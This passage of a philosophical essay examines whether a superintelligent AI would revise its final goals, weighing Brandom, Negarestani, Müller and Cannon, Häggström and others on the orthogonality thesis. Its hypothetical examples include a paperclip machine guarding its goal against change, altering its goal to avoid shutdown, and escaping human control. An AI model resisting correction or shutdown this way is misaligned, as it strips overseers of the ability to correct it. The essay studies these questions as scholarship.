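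A person must still be able to tell, at least roughly, what follows from what in order to give and ask for reasons. But extra problem-solving power does not make a participant more sapient. A program that could find all the cracks in a country's bridges might not be sapient, even though a slow thinker who takes back what he can't defend is.

Bostrom could accept all of this, since sapience as Brandom describes it is not a degree of instrumental skill. The examples of the parrot and the gauge suggest that reliability has little to do with answerability. An inhumanist can object that these are very simple cases. A system that was accurate about everything couldn't store a separate response for every situation. It would have to work out that a cracked girder weakens a bridge, and become less confident in the bridge when it learned of the crack, much as Ruth gives up a claim she can no longer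 defend.

The resemblance is real, but a weather model also changes its forecast when new readings come in, and no one thinks it has answered for the old one. Brandom's definitions don't settle whether a much more capable predictor would be different, because they specify what a claim is, not whether a system must make claims to get things right. A similar disagreement arises over language models, which Kublikowski thinks do not understand what they write.

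### Rules and the practices behind them

If making a claim means accepting norms, accepting them can't consist only in learning rules and then applying them. Wittgenstein explained why in his *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagined a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two. After 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His teacher can give him another rule that explains what "adding two" means, but he may apply that one strangely too, and then need a further rule for applying it. If applying a rule correctly always meant following another rule, nobody could ever apply one correctly.

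Ruth and Owen would have the same trouble. A manual might define a crack as a gap more than two millimetres deep, and a second might explain how to measure depth, but at some point somebody has to use the instrument properly without a manual.

Brandom concludes that explicit rules depend on norms that people follow in practice without having stated them. He calls this view pragmatism and contrasts it with platonism, the view that every skill rests on some principle that could be put into words. His modern example of platonism is symbolic artificial intelligence, the attempt to explain thought as the manipulation of symbols according to definite rules.

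It doesn't follow that acting correctly is just doing what people regularly do. What the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both "add two" and "add two up to 1000 and four after that", so his past behaviour doesn't single out one pattern that he has now broken. Brandom looks instead at how people respond to what others do. He imagines a tribe that beats anyone who enters a certain hut without showing a leaf from a rare tree. The leaves serve as licences to enter the hut, even if nobody has formulated a rule.

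Putting a norm into words is still useful, because people can then criticise it. People who used "Boche", a hostile word for Germans, inferred that a man was cruel because he was German, usually without saying so. Once somebody says openly that all Germans are unusually cruel, anyone can reply by mentioning Bach or Goethe. Similarly, if Owen says, "If a main girder is cracked, the bridge is unsafe," he and Ruth can argue about their standard of safety as well as about this bridge. Brandom thinks this is what words like "if" and "not" are for. Creatures without them could still be rational, since they could give reasons, but they couldn't discuss which inferences are good. Negarestani's idea that people bring about an *ought* by explicitly acknowledging an implicit norm relies on the same step from following a norm in practice to stating it.

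### Norms or a pattern of attitudes?

The tribe and its hut also suggest the main objection to Brandom's account. An anthropologist could describe everything the tribe does without using any normative words. Some people go in without leaves, others hit them, and after a while fewer people go in without leaves. The tribe treats the intruders as having done wrong, but it doesn't follow that they have. If being committed is only being treated as committed, the manager's score for Ruth just records some people's attitudes, and no *ought* follows from the fact that people have those attitudes.

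Brandom agrees that attitudes bring norms into existence, but he denies that the attitudes always amount to blows and rewards. The tribe might show its approval of a man by giving him a leaf that permits him to enter the hut, even if he has no interest in going in. One can't explain what the tribe did for him without mentioning that permission. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), his first full statement of the theory, Brandom adds that attitudes can themselves be correct or incorrect. For example, a guard who beat a man carrying a leaf would be making a mistake. The objector can say that calling it a mistake only expresses another attitude. Brandom replies that this attitude can be correct or incorrect too, and he accepts that his explanation never reaches attitudes that no norm governs. His position is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who already doubts that norms exist.

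Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that commitment is a normative notion and argues that commitment and entitlement can't be analogous to obligation and permission in the way Brandom claims. Someone obliged to do something is normally also permitted to do it, whereas Ruth can remain committed to her claim after losing her entitlement to it. The woman with the copper coin also doesn't seem to neglect a duty if she never thinks about its melting point. Her "commitment" to the melting point may mean only that it follows from what she said. Brandom can answer that a claim does bring certain duties, because the speaker has to acknowledge its consequences and give reasons for it when someone properly challenges her. These duties make Ruth answerable in a way that mere entailment would not.

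Brandom's best reply to the main objection is that people can be wrong about what their claims commit them to. Suppose Alice says that Benjamin Franklin was a printer, but doesn't know that he invented bifocals. A listener who knows this can say that she has unknowingly committed herself to the claim that the inventor of bifocals was a printer. Her commitments therefore go beyond those she acknowledges. The listener could also be wrong, and somebody else could correct him. Everyone who keeps score of commitments has to distinguish between what a person thinks follows from a claim and what really follows.

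A whole community can make a mistake in this sense. Suppose Ruth, Owen and the manager all agree that the bridge is safe, but it has a hidden crack. They are all wrong by their own standards, since each would take the claim back on discovering the crack. They answer to one another for their reasons, but whether the claim is correct depends on the condition of the bridge.

This explains why people who make claims can't regard their own norms as merely a pattern of attitudes. It less clearly refutes the anthropologist, who can add that members of the tribe distinguish between seeming right and being right. Brandom answers that anyone who describes the members as making claims, and not just noises, is already keeping score on them.

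A machine that studied people only to predict them would be in a similar position to the anthropologist. To learn about girders from what engineers say, it would have to combine their statements with what it already took to be true, as Alice's listener did with Franklin and bifocals. To that extent it would be more than a spectator, but this would give it, at most, commitments about girders. It could still treat moral talk purely as evidence about people's psychology, much as the anthropologist treats the hut.

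## The inhumanist argument from commitments to revisable ends

A paperclip machine could have commitments about girders and still keep its goal. To threaten the orthogonality thesis, an inhumanist has to show that a rational agent's final goals are commitments too, and that the agent must give them up if it can't justify them. *The Labor of the Inhuman* contains most of what such an argument needs, although Negarestani wrote it against antihumanists, conservative humanists and what he called kitsch Marxists, who meet every proposal with a stock question such as "who decides?"

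Suppose the founders of a republic declare all citizens equal and assume that citizens are men who own land. Their grandchildren notice that the declaration gives no reason to exclude tenants or women. The founders never intended to include them, but the grandchildren can't honestly keep affirming the declaration while ignoring what follows from it. Once they act on this, citizens are no longer only the landowning men the founders had pictured. Negarestani thinks a commitment to humanity works the same way. He describes revision as travelling backwards from the future, because later consequences change what people take their original commitment to have been.

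Nobody can work out the result in advance because the reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that a new premise can overturn an earlier conclusion as well as add to it. Someone who hears that a neighbour keeps a large bird may conclude that it can fly, then drop that conclusion on learning that it is an ostrich.

### The argument in six steps

A version of the argument that applies to final goals would run as follows:

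1. *General intelligence in the full sense is sapience.* This paraphrases Negarestani, who describes a philosophical project of general intelligence in which intelligence maintains and extends its own autonomy, and who treats autonomous practices as the mark of sapience.
2. *To be sapient is to undertake commitments.* This is close to his text. He defines sapience by a movement back and forth between claims and actions, and he describes making a commitment in the same terms.
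3. *Whoever undertakes a commitment must trace its consequences and repair any conflicts among them.* He says this outright.
4. *Only reason can assess reason.* This is also his. Reason, he writes, "cannot be assessed or revised by anything other than itself".
5. *No commitment is exempt from revision, and an agent's ends are among its commitments.* He writes that a commitment that prevents revision ought to be updated, and that if nobody can update it, "it ought to be discarded". Applying this to final goals is reconstruction.
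6. *So no sapient agent has a fixed, arbitrary final goal.* This is reconstruction too.

The premises are about what an agent must or ought to do, but the conclusion is that no sapient agent has a fixed, arbitrary goal. Strictly, the premises support only the weaker conclusion that no sapient agent is entitled to keep such a goal. A goal can also be arbitrary without being fixed. Someone who chose a hobby by tossing a coin has an arbitrary goal, but may drop it tomorrow.

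Equating general intelligence with sapience is harmless as a definition, but it doesn't show that a machine with the planning skill Bostrom has in mind would be sapient. Negarestani does give a reason to think that engineers could build a sapient machine. He holds that practices such as asserting and inferring break down into simpler abilities that are not yet reasoning, such as sorting things by colour or withholding a word after somebody has corrected its use. If engineers can build each of these abilities and combine them in the right way, they can build something that reasons. He calls this the automation of reason, and warns that he doesn't mean the same process repeated over and over, since new abilities make further ones possible. The proposal counts against the idea that thought is magical, but it doesn't imply that every very capable machine will be sapient.

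### Reason as its own judge

Negarestani holds that only reason can assess reason, but he accepts that reason has a history and depends on language and social practice. The autonomy of reason, as he calls it, concerns how people assess an inference, whatever caused them to make it. For example, if a juror thinks a defendant is innocent because he has a kind face, his face explains her opinion, but only the evidence can show whether she is right.

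The same applies to doubts about reasoning in general. Suppose a sceptic argues that people shouldn't trust their conclusions because they reason only as evolution made them reason. The only way to judge this argument is to ask whether its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows.

This seems right, but an inhumanist needs more. Hume could have agreed that only an argument can correct an argument, and added that no argument can establish what anyone should want for its own sake. He wrote that reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions. Negarestani says nearly the reverse: "To be free one must be a slave to reason." His view requires reason to have authority over ends as well as over arguments, which doesn't follow from the claim that only arguments can correct arguments.

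### Beliefs and ends

Negarestani tries to show that ends are subject to reason by counting practical commitments alongside assertions. A sapient being takes things to be true by thinking and makes things true by acting, and it has to keep adjusting each to the other. On this view, intentions are commitments just as beliefs are. If Ruth, the engineer, intends to attend one meeting in Leeds and another in Cardiff, both at noon, she has to give up one of those intentions, just as she would have to give up one of two incompatible beliefs.

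However, Ruth can conclude from the conflict only that she can't keep both intentions. A belief can be wrong even when it conflicts with nothing else a person thinks, because it also has to fit the facts. Ruth's belief in the bridge was wrong if there was a crack she had never heard about. It is much less clear what a single end would have to fit. The paperclip machine has only one final goal, so no other final goal can conflict with it, and the machine's other aims all give way to it. A moral realist could say that the goal fails to fit the moral facts. But that would be an additional premise, and not an obvious one for Negarestani, who traces norms to what people acknowledge in shared practices.

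An inhumanist might answer that an agent must be entitled to its ends. Anyone can ask the machine why it makes paperclips, and if it has no answer, it is in the same position as Ruth when she repeated her claim without giving a reason. But people also have ends they can't justify further. Someone who listens to music for its own sake can say little more than that she enjoys it, and few would ask her to stop. If an end is improper whenever its holder can't justify it further, perhaps every final end is improper. The inhumanist could instead accept some ends until somebody finds a good objection to them, but would then still need a good objection to making paperclips.

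Negarestani's text suggests a test for goals. He thinks people ought to update any commitment that prevents revision and fails to maintain the scope for constructing new things. A machine that turned every reasoning being into paperclips would end all revision, so its goal fails this test. This is probably the best ground in his work for condemning the paperclip goal, but it doesn't rule out every arbitrary goal. Someone who spent a long life counting the sand grains on Boracay, without harming anyone, would leave everyone else as free to revise their commitments as before.

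The test is also a commitment. If it is open to revision like all the others, an agent might abandon it and then commit permanently to making paperclips. If it isn't, one commitment is exempt from revision, and Newson's objection to Wolfendale also applies here, because keeping reason going has become a fixed final end. Negarestani comes close to accepting this when he says reason's main objective is "to maintain and enhance itself". He could add that this end isn't arbitrary, since anyone who argues against it is relying on it. Constitutivists, who derive binding norms from the nature of agency, try to defend this kind of reply.

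Wolfendale, whom Negarestani thanks for his help with the essay, connects reason and ends more directly. By his definition of autonomy, an agent that could never revise its final goal would not be autonomous. This fills the gap in the argument, but he calls current AI systems intelligent even though they lack this autonomy. He would therefore need a separate argument that the most powerful systems can't also lack control over their ends.

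In *Prometheanism and Its Critics* (2014), Brassier defends Prometheanism, the view that there is no reason to assume a predetermined limit to what we can achieve or to how we can transform ourselves. He was answering the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who feared that re-engineering human nature would upset a balance between what is given to us and what we make. Brassier sees no good reason to treat the given as off limits, which removes one argument for leaving an end alone. By the same reasoning, the fact that programmers gave a machine the goal of making paperclips is no reason for it to keep that goal.

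Being able to revise an end is not a reason to drop it. A being that recognised no limits on how it might remake itself could remake itself into one whose final end is making paperclips. Brassier would object that he means self-transformation guided by reasons, not by whim. That is fair, but it brings back the question of what reason there could be against a final end that conflicts with nothing else the agent wants.

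### Who does the revising

The argument's conclusion concerns single agents, yet Negarestani says that rational agency is "not personal, individual, or necessarily biological". He thinks of reasoning as something done by a "we" whose boundaries are open to negotiation. His book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) develops the idea through Hegel's concept of *Geist*, or spirit. An account of the book in Triple Ampersand (2023) describes Negarestani as following Hegel in modelling mind on a community of rational agents. On this view, a mind owes its unity partly to the language it shares with others.

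A community can revise a commitment even if some of its members never do. Geologists came to accept that continents move, although Harold Jeffreys, one of the leading geophysicists of his century, rejected the idea until he died. Jeffreys was still a rational agent. If the duty to keep commitments open to revision falls on the community, then one member with a fixed goal doesn't count against the inhumanist theory.

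If a superintelligent paperclip machine belongs to a community of reasoners, the others can challenge its goal, but it may ignore them. If it belongs to no such community, it is hard to see how it could be sapient on Negarestani's account, and if it isn't sapient, the argument doesn't apply to it. An inhumanist could imagine a machine that contained its own community of thousands of copies that checked one another's work. The copies would catch many factual errors, such as errors about steel, but they would all want paperclips, so none of them would have a motive to challenge the goal.

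Negarestani's texts support the collective reading better than the individual one. This is a problem for the argument, because the collective reading has less bearing on a single machine's goal.

### From obligation to conduct

Even if every agent has a duty to stay open to revision, it doesn't follow that any agent will revise anything, just as a club can have a procedure for changing its rules and never use it.

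Negarestani sometimes writes as if the nature of commitment settled the matter. He says a commitment is "as good as an empty utterance" if nobody works out what else it involves. Taken strictly, this means that a person who never examines a goal isn't committed to it. All genuine commitments would then be under examination, but only by definition, and the definition would exclude much of what people want and do. Nobody could fully meet the standard, because every claim has endlessly many consequences.

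On a milder reading, a commitment obliges its holder to trace the consequences that matter or that somebody raises as a challenge. Lazy people then have commitments like everyone else. A paperclip machine might have them too, and both could neglect their obligations for ever.

Negarestani's complaints fit the milder reading better. He says that being human doesn't by itself give people the ability to connect with the consequences of being human. That ability takes work, and he finds it fundamentally lacking in current political projects. He warns that Marxists who don't connect their commitments to one another end up with "a burlesque of critique". These people can give and ask for reasons but have failed to revise, so by his account reason doesn't guarantee revision.

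It is true that he often calls reason a compulsion, but he means an obligation, which an agent can fail to meet.

### Le's charge of dogmatic humanism

Vincent Le, who defends Land, raised a different objection in 2019. According to Negarestani's Triple Ampersand polemic, Le accuses neorationalists of dogmatic humanism because they insist that a mind must meet certain social and linguistic conditions. Le suspects that these conditions are idealisations of ourselves, and expects superior intelligences to filter them out better than argument could, with demonstration replacing discussion, so that "only time will tell".

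This view has some merit. Brandom developed his account of commitment by thinking about people who talk to one another. On his account, a being that was excellent at predicting and building things but never asked anyone for a reason would not count as sapient. That might show that the being lacked something, or that philosophers had mistaken human conversational habits for the nature of mind.

Negarestani replies that being human, in his sense, is an entitlement that can pass to anything able to enter what he calls the space of judgment. Anyone who recognises a machine as a rational agent also takes on duties towards it and must not treat it as a tool. This answers the suspicion that he favours his own species, but not the suspicion that he favours one kind of mind, since a machine still has to give and accept reasons to qualify.

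He also argues that "only time will tell" undermines itself, because whoever says it is offering a reason while pretending that reasons are obsolete. This is a good reply to Le, who was making an argument, but it doesn't apply to a machine that never argues. Such a machine could ignore reasons without contradicting itself, because it would never have claimed that anyone should listen to its own reasons.

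### The restatement of December 2025

The polemic is also Negarestani's fullest recent statement of his own position. He presents the inhuman as a power of revision inside the human. Chatonsky's *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude* similarly contrasts Land's inhuman, which is absolute and lies outside human beings, with Negarestani's, which lies within them and makes rational debate possible. Negarestani adds that this power includes the capacity to transform one's own criteria of success. An agent's final goal is presumably its ultimate criterion of success, so here he comes closer than in 2014 to saying that ends are open to revision. But he still describes a capacity, which an agent may or may not use.

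He also trusts revision less than the 2014 essay might suggest. He now writes that a creature that revises its views "can manufacture better errors as easily as better truths". For example, a drug company whose trial has failed can revise its claims by admitting the failure or by switching to a more flattering measure of success. Outsiders can tell which it did if a public register shows what the company originally said it would measure.

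Negarestani therefore defines rationality as a set of practices that subject revisions to resistance, such as counterargument and replication. He asks for procedures that require claims to survive challenges others can reconstruct, and that leave a record distinguishing learning from mere amplification. These procedures must be public, by which he means open to challenge rather than decided by majority vote. He thinks only institutions can deal with sophisticated deception on a large scale, though he doesn't consider them pure.

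To show why shared procedures are necessary, he cites a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In its usual form, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment and refuse to put it down, each will wait forever for a second fork. Cleverer philosophers with the same habits would starve too. The philosophers need a rule about who picks up which fork first.

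In 2014 Negarestani had already written that rationalism can't institute systematic revision by itself and is no substitute for a political project. But by 2025 the argument relies much more on institutions, which matters for the dispute with Bostrom. If agents need counterarguments and public records to revise honestly, then a machine's intelligence alone gives little assurance that it will correct its goals, or correct them for the better.

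In the restatement, Negarestani also says that people can describe where an AI model came from, but the model has no memory of that origin and "projects futures it cannot want". If he is right, current models have no ends of their own to revise. He adds that if a more powerful machine couldn't bind itself by norms, calling it superintelligent would grant sovereignty to "a mechanism that cannot be cross-examined". This is an objection to honouring such a machine. It leaves open whether one could exist, and a paperclip maximiser might fit his description.

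He demands that any power over us remain intelligible enough for us to correct it. Bostrom or Yudkowsky could agree with that. But institutions can correct only what they can restrain, so his demand offers little protection against a machine strong enough to ignore them.

### A criterion without a forecast

In 2026 a response to *The Superdark Factory*, a paper about automated companies, narrowed the argument further. The paper, by thejaymo with Marek Poliks and other members of the Disintegrator team, imagines a factory with no people inside. The factory decides what to make, how to make it and why, and keeps redesigning itself to do so better. Its builders want it to exceed their own abilities, so they can't prescribe in advance what it will do.

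*A Darkness unto Itself*, the response published by Triple Ampersand, has the same author as *Deep Objects, Broken Metabolism*. It points out that the factory's architect gives up command over what happens inside. The architect first sets the conditions under which the factory will organise itself, and afterwards has influence only at the boundary, through a charter.

The response defends the account of rational agency in *Intelligence and Spirit*. To be a rational agent, a system must enter a normative space in which it can justify, criticise and revise commitments in the light of reasons. A system can act and reconfigure itself without doing any of this. The response does, however, abandon the book's picture of how artificial intelligence would develop. Sapience remains the criterion for rational or general artificial agency, but it is no longer the likely outcome of contemporary AI, whose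 power to act can grow without the rational integration that sapience involves.

With this change, equating general intelligence with sapience tells us which systems would count as rational agents, but no longer helps predict what engineers will build. The six-step argument may still hold for rational agents, but it no longer gives reason to expect that the most powerful machines will be among them. It is therefore a weaker objection to the likelihood version of the orthogonality thesis. It is also a weaker objection to the possibility version, since the response suggests that machines without sapience have so far been gaining capability.

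The factory is also a problem for the idea that control over one's ends is a mark of reason. It determines its own objectives, which sounds like autonomy as Wolfendale understands it. But it might replace one objective with another only because the new one was easier to optimise, without ever considering whether either was worth pursuing. Its goals could then all be arbitrary, even though none of them would be fixed.

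The response is a more demanding test of agency. An intelligence has agency to the extent that it can tell which of its conditions are accidents of inheritance and which are structural, and then change the accidental ones without damaging the functions they support. A paperclip machine would pass if it recognised its goal as an accident of its programming and replaced it while keeping its other abilities intact. But if it can do that, those abilities never depended on that goal, and the machine could have kept planning just as well for paperclips.

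## Whether a generally intelligent system would question its own goals

A machine that could replace its goal would still need a reason to do so. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that any machine intelligent enough to endanger humanity would be able to ask whether its goal was good. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction, from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Together they seem to imply that such an AI might pursue a goal that kills us all.

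Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, and such a being might well escape our control. In the second premise, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

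### Two kinds of intelligence

The argument could be repaired by making both premises about general intelligence. But people can reflect on their goals. Someone whose parents had brought her up to count sand grains could wonder whether it was worth doing, and stop. A machine that surpassed us at nearly everything should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon consider four ways of denying this. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do it, reflect without ever revising them, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They answer that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

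The other way is to make both premises about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it processes only the game. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to consider a wider situation as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to decide which goals matter as the battle changes. A machine that could reconsider all its other goals as the general does would presumably question its final goal too.

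Müller and Cannon imagine a much-improved AlphaGo. People who accept the usual argument expect it to think of robbing a bank to pay for a bribe, but never to think, "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first thought but rule out the second.

Their own examples suggest where the line might be. The general may give up a battle to win the war, but she never questions the war. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point is for both to enjoy the game. She cares about the child's enjoyment as well as winning. Neither of them judges a final goal without relying on another goal.

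*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the word "intelligence" for accepting a goal and optimising for it, and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. It considers the objection that a truly intelligent agent would be wise anyway, because harming people or causing irreversible losses would make any goal harder to achieve. That is often true for humans, but it would be less true for a machine so powerful that nobody it harmed could hinder it.

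### Häggström's reply

Häggström argues that the case for existential risk needs only instrumental intelligence. Turning the world into paperclips would take enormous skill at achieving a goal, but nothing more. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. On this view, realising that one can bribe an opponent is just more skilful planning.

He accepts much of what Müller and Cannon say about reflection. A superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since humans can. It would also act on whatever goal it ended up with, because in AI research a system's goal is what it acts towards. How often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question and may depend on its design. He disagrees with them mainly about whether reflection would lead the system to revise that goal.

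Häggström addresses the thoughts that the Go machine supposedly can't have by distinguishing between being able to consider a claim and being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon consists of green cheese, because that is false. To a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so it would reject the claim that killing all humans has negative utility even if it doesn't change the number of wins.

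Müller and Cannon could object that this isn't what they meant by "utility". Häggström has a better answer, which lets them choose the meaning. Suppose they mean that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could work out that this is true and still not be motivated by it.

Dung makes the same point by distinguishing the ability to reconsider a goal from a motive to change it. A superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and always know what it ought to do. It could then recognise that its goal was bad, but it would have a motive to change it only if doing so served something it already wanted. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an agent can have, not what it can think about, so Müller and Cannon are mistaken when they say that it denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals.

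Müller and Cannon consider a machine that has moral insight but no moral motivation. They say anyone who relies on this possibility no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. It is hard to see why, since a brilliant machine that knows its goal is bad and pursues it anyway would be an example of what is possible according to the thesis.

### Goal preservation in numbers

Häggström argues that the machine would have no such motive because it needs a criterion for comparing goals. Suppose someone suggests that it should preserve ecosystems instead of making paperclips. Its goal while considering the suggestion is still to make paperclips, so it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. This is the usual argument for goal preservation, the tendency of goal-directed systems to keep their final goals.

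Suppose the machine expects there to be 1,000,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 1,000 if it adopts the goal of growing healthy forests instead. It judges the switch by its present goal, so it keeps that goal, even though switching might be much better for forests. If someone else were about to change its goal, it would give up as many as 999,000 paperclips to prevent it.

A machine can also be unsure what its goal is. Suppose its designers told it to make "standard clips", and it assigns a probability of 0.6 to their having meant steel clips (reading A) and 0.4 to their having meant plastic ones (reading B). It earns 100 points for making the right kind and none for making the wrong kind, and it loses 5 points if it finds out which kind they meant.

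| What the machine does | Value if A is right | Value if B is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on A at once | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Acts on B at once | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Inquires, then acts correctly | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The machine will inquire as long as doing so loses it less than 40, the difference between the 100 it can get if it knows the answer and the 60 it can expect if it doesn't. If it learns that the designers meant plastic, it will stop making steel clips. It will have corrected a belief about its goal, which was always to make whatever the designers meant by "standard clips", though an onlooker might think the goal itself had changed.

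The inquiry also never covers whether clips are worth making. Bostrom notes that in formal models of this kind, information has no value to an agent if it couldn't affect any of the agent's decisions. A proof that all clips are pointless would have no value to this machine, because it would go on making them.

The result would be different if the designers had told the machine to do whatever is most worth doing. It would then have reason to study ethics, and it might behave much as inhumanists expect a rational agent to, but this would be because of the goal it started with. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip machine couldn't recognise, by some more fundamental measure of value, that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips.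 Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier.

This answer seems too easy, because it reclassifies any final goal that changes as not having been final. Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. The theory would fail if there were an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would have to act on. He doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Since the argument concludes only that AI poses a risk, he thinks this possibility reduces the risk without removing it.

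### Whether dropping a goal is a mistake

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) give a different argument against goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. The usual argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. But a machine that gives up its goal of making paperclips doesn't thereby fail to take suitable means to a goal it has. It will make few paperclips afterwards, but by then it will no longer have the goal of making them.

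A critic replied to Southan and colleagues with a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing to do something necessary to get one. Southan and colleagues hold that means-rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal if they will no longer have that goal when they fail.

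The disagreement partly depends on how an agent evaluates the future. In the online discussion of the paper, one participant wrote down two possibilities:

- maximise Σ V₀(sₜ)
- maximise Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is the value of that state according to the agent's present goal, and Vₜ is its value according to whatever goal the agent has at time t. An agent that uses the first formula will protect its goal. For an agent that uses the second, the 999,000 missing paperclips no longer matter once it has switched goals. The participant pointed out that such an agent would want to give itself a very easy goal.

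Southan says that the argument doesn't depend on any particular formula and isn't a prediction of what agents will do. Southan also agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. These points make the paper less relevant to safety than it first appears. If engineers build a machine that judges the future by its present goal, it will tend to protect that goal whether or not rationality requires it to. And if rationality merely permits the machine to drop its goal, that is no reason to expect it to adopt a better one.

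### When changing a goal pays

Bostrom himself lists four kinds of exception to goal preservation. If others can see an agent's goals, the agent may gain by changing them. For example, a machine that nobody trusts might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others check that it had. An agent may also change its goals to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about them. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Finally, it may delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will rarely affect its decisions.

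Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip machine whose programmers will probably turn it off. To prevent this, it changes its goal so that it cares equally about paperclips and what the programmers want. Suppose that if it keeps its old goal, it has a 0.7 chance of being turned off before it makes any paperclips and a 0.3 chance of making 1,000,000, so it can expect to make 300,000. If it would be safe with the new goal and could expect to make 400,000, it will switch. But it gains nothing from the change unless the programmers can see that it is genuine.

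In a more extreme example from Häggström, a more powerful AI kidnaps the machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the kidnapper will destroy it, along with every paperclip the kidnapper comes across. If it obeys, the kidnapper will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The machine obeys for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström adds that it might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a disputed theory of rational choice intended partly to protect agents from this sort of blackmail.

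In both stories the system chooses its new goal on the basis of its old one, whether or not the new one is more worthwhile. The machine that wants to become compassionate is more like the agent inhumanists have in mind, but it too acts on something it already wanted.

The calculation is also more complicated for an agent with several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying in existence may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together. The same is true of keeping a goal. A machine with the goals of making paperclips, cleaning rivers and earning its owner's approval might do better overall by giving up the first.

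Designers may even be able to build goals that an agent has no incentive to protect. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines such goals and adds a test for whether a goal gives an agent an incentive to get that goal changed. The test caps the value of a change so that, judged by the agent's present goal, having a new goal is never better than keeping the old one. If the cap alters which actions are best, the present goal gives the agent an incentive to tamper with it. The kidnapped machine's goal would fail the test, because obeying was attractive only for the heap of paperclips.

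Whether a machine preserves its goal therefore depends on how its designers build the goal and on what other agents do. This is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent machine will guard its goals, but it doesn't support the case against orthogonality, because a machine that lets its designers replace its goal will pursue whatever goal they choose, including making paperclips.

### Choosing a goal without a standard

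In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) rejects the whole argument for goal preservation. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it can reach a destination without human help. Totschnig claims that a generally intelligent machine could be autonomous in Wolfendale's stronger sense of setting its own goals.

One of his reasons is that an agent's understanding of its goal may shift as it learns about the world. The other, which he thinks is incontrovertible, is that a generally intelligent machine would judge whether to accept the goal at all. It would understand what goals are, and know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value or principle and is otherwise "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised.

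Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will. But if values come from the machine's own will, and it wills that there be more paperclips, then its goal already has a basis and it has no need to change it.

A more general objection is that a choice needs a standard. Suppose the machine gives up paperclips to protect rivers because it values living things. Then that value was its standard, and it is unclear how the machine came to have it. If it chose the value by some further standard, the same question arises about that standard. If it used no standard, its choice was arbitrary, and so is its new goal. Totschnig says that goals get their authority from higher values, but he doesn't explain how a machine could choose its highest value.

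He could reply that people reason about ends without first settling on a standard. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. For example, a woman who wants to do something useful in her retirement may spend months working out what that would be. Her idea of usefulness may change along the way, so she isn't searching for means to a fixed end. But she started out wanting to be useful, and someone who didn't want this would have no reason to follow her reasoning. The paperclip machine would similarly need to start out caring about something besides paperclips.

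In Blackman's podcast interview *Existentialist Risk*, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen defend a view like Totschnig's. They argue that an artificial general intelligence would have the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values people gave it. Even if they are right, a system could be free to reject a value and still have no motive to do so.

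Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip machine, but also that we can't hope for a superhuman AI that stays under our control. The hopeful conclusion doesn't follow, because if nobody can predict which values a machine will come to recognise, nobody can be sure that it will care about human beings. It might even reason its way out of good values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad warn that an AI's values could change drastically in response to philosophical arguments, such as arguments that our values are suspect because of how they evolved.

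### Why people revise their ends

People do change what they live for. Totschnig's example is a woman who devotes herself to a political cause for many years, then gives it up for her family. One explanation is that she always cared about both but had never ranked them until they conflicted and she had to decide which mattered more. Müller and Cannon themselves say that people often reflect on their goals because those goals conflict, but a machine with only one final goal would never have to.

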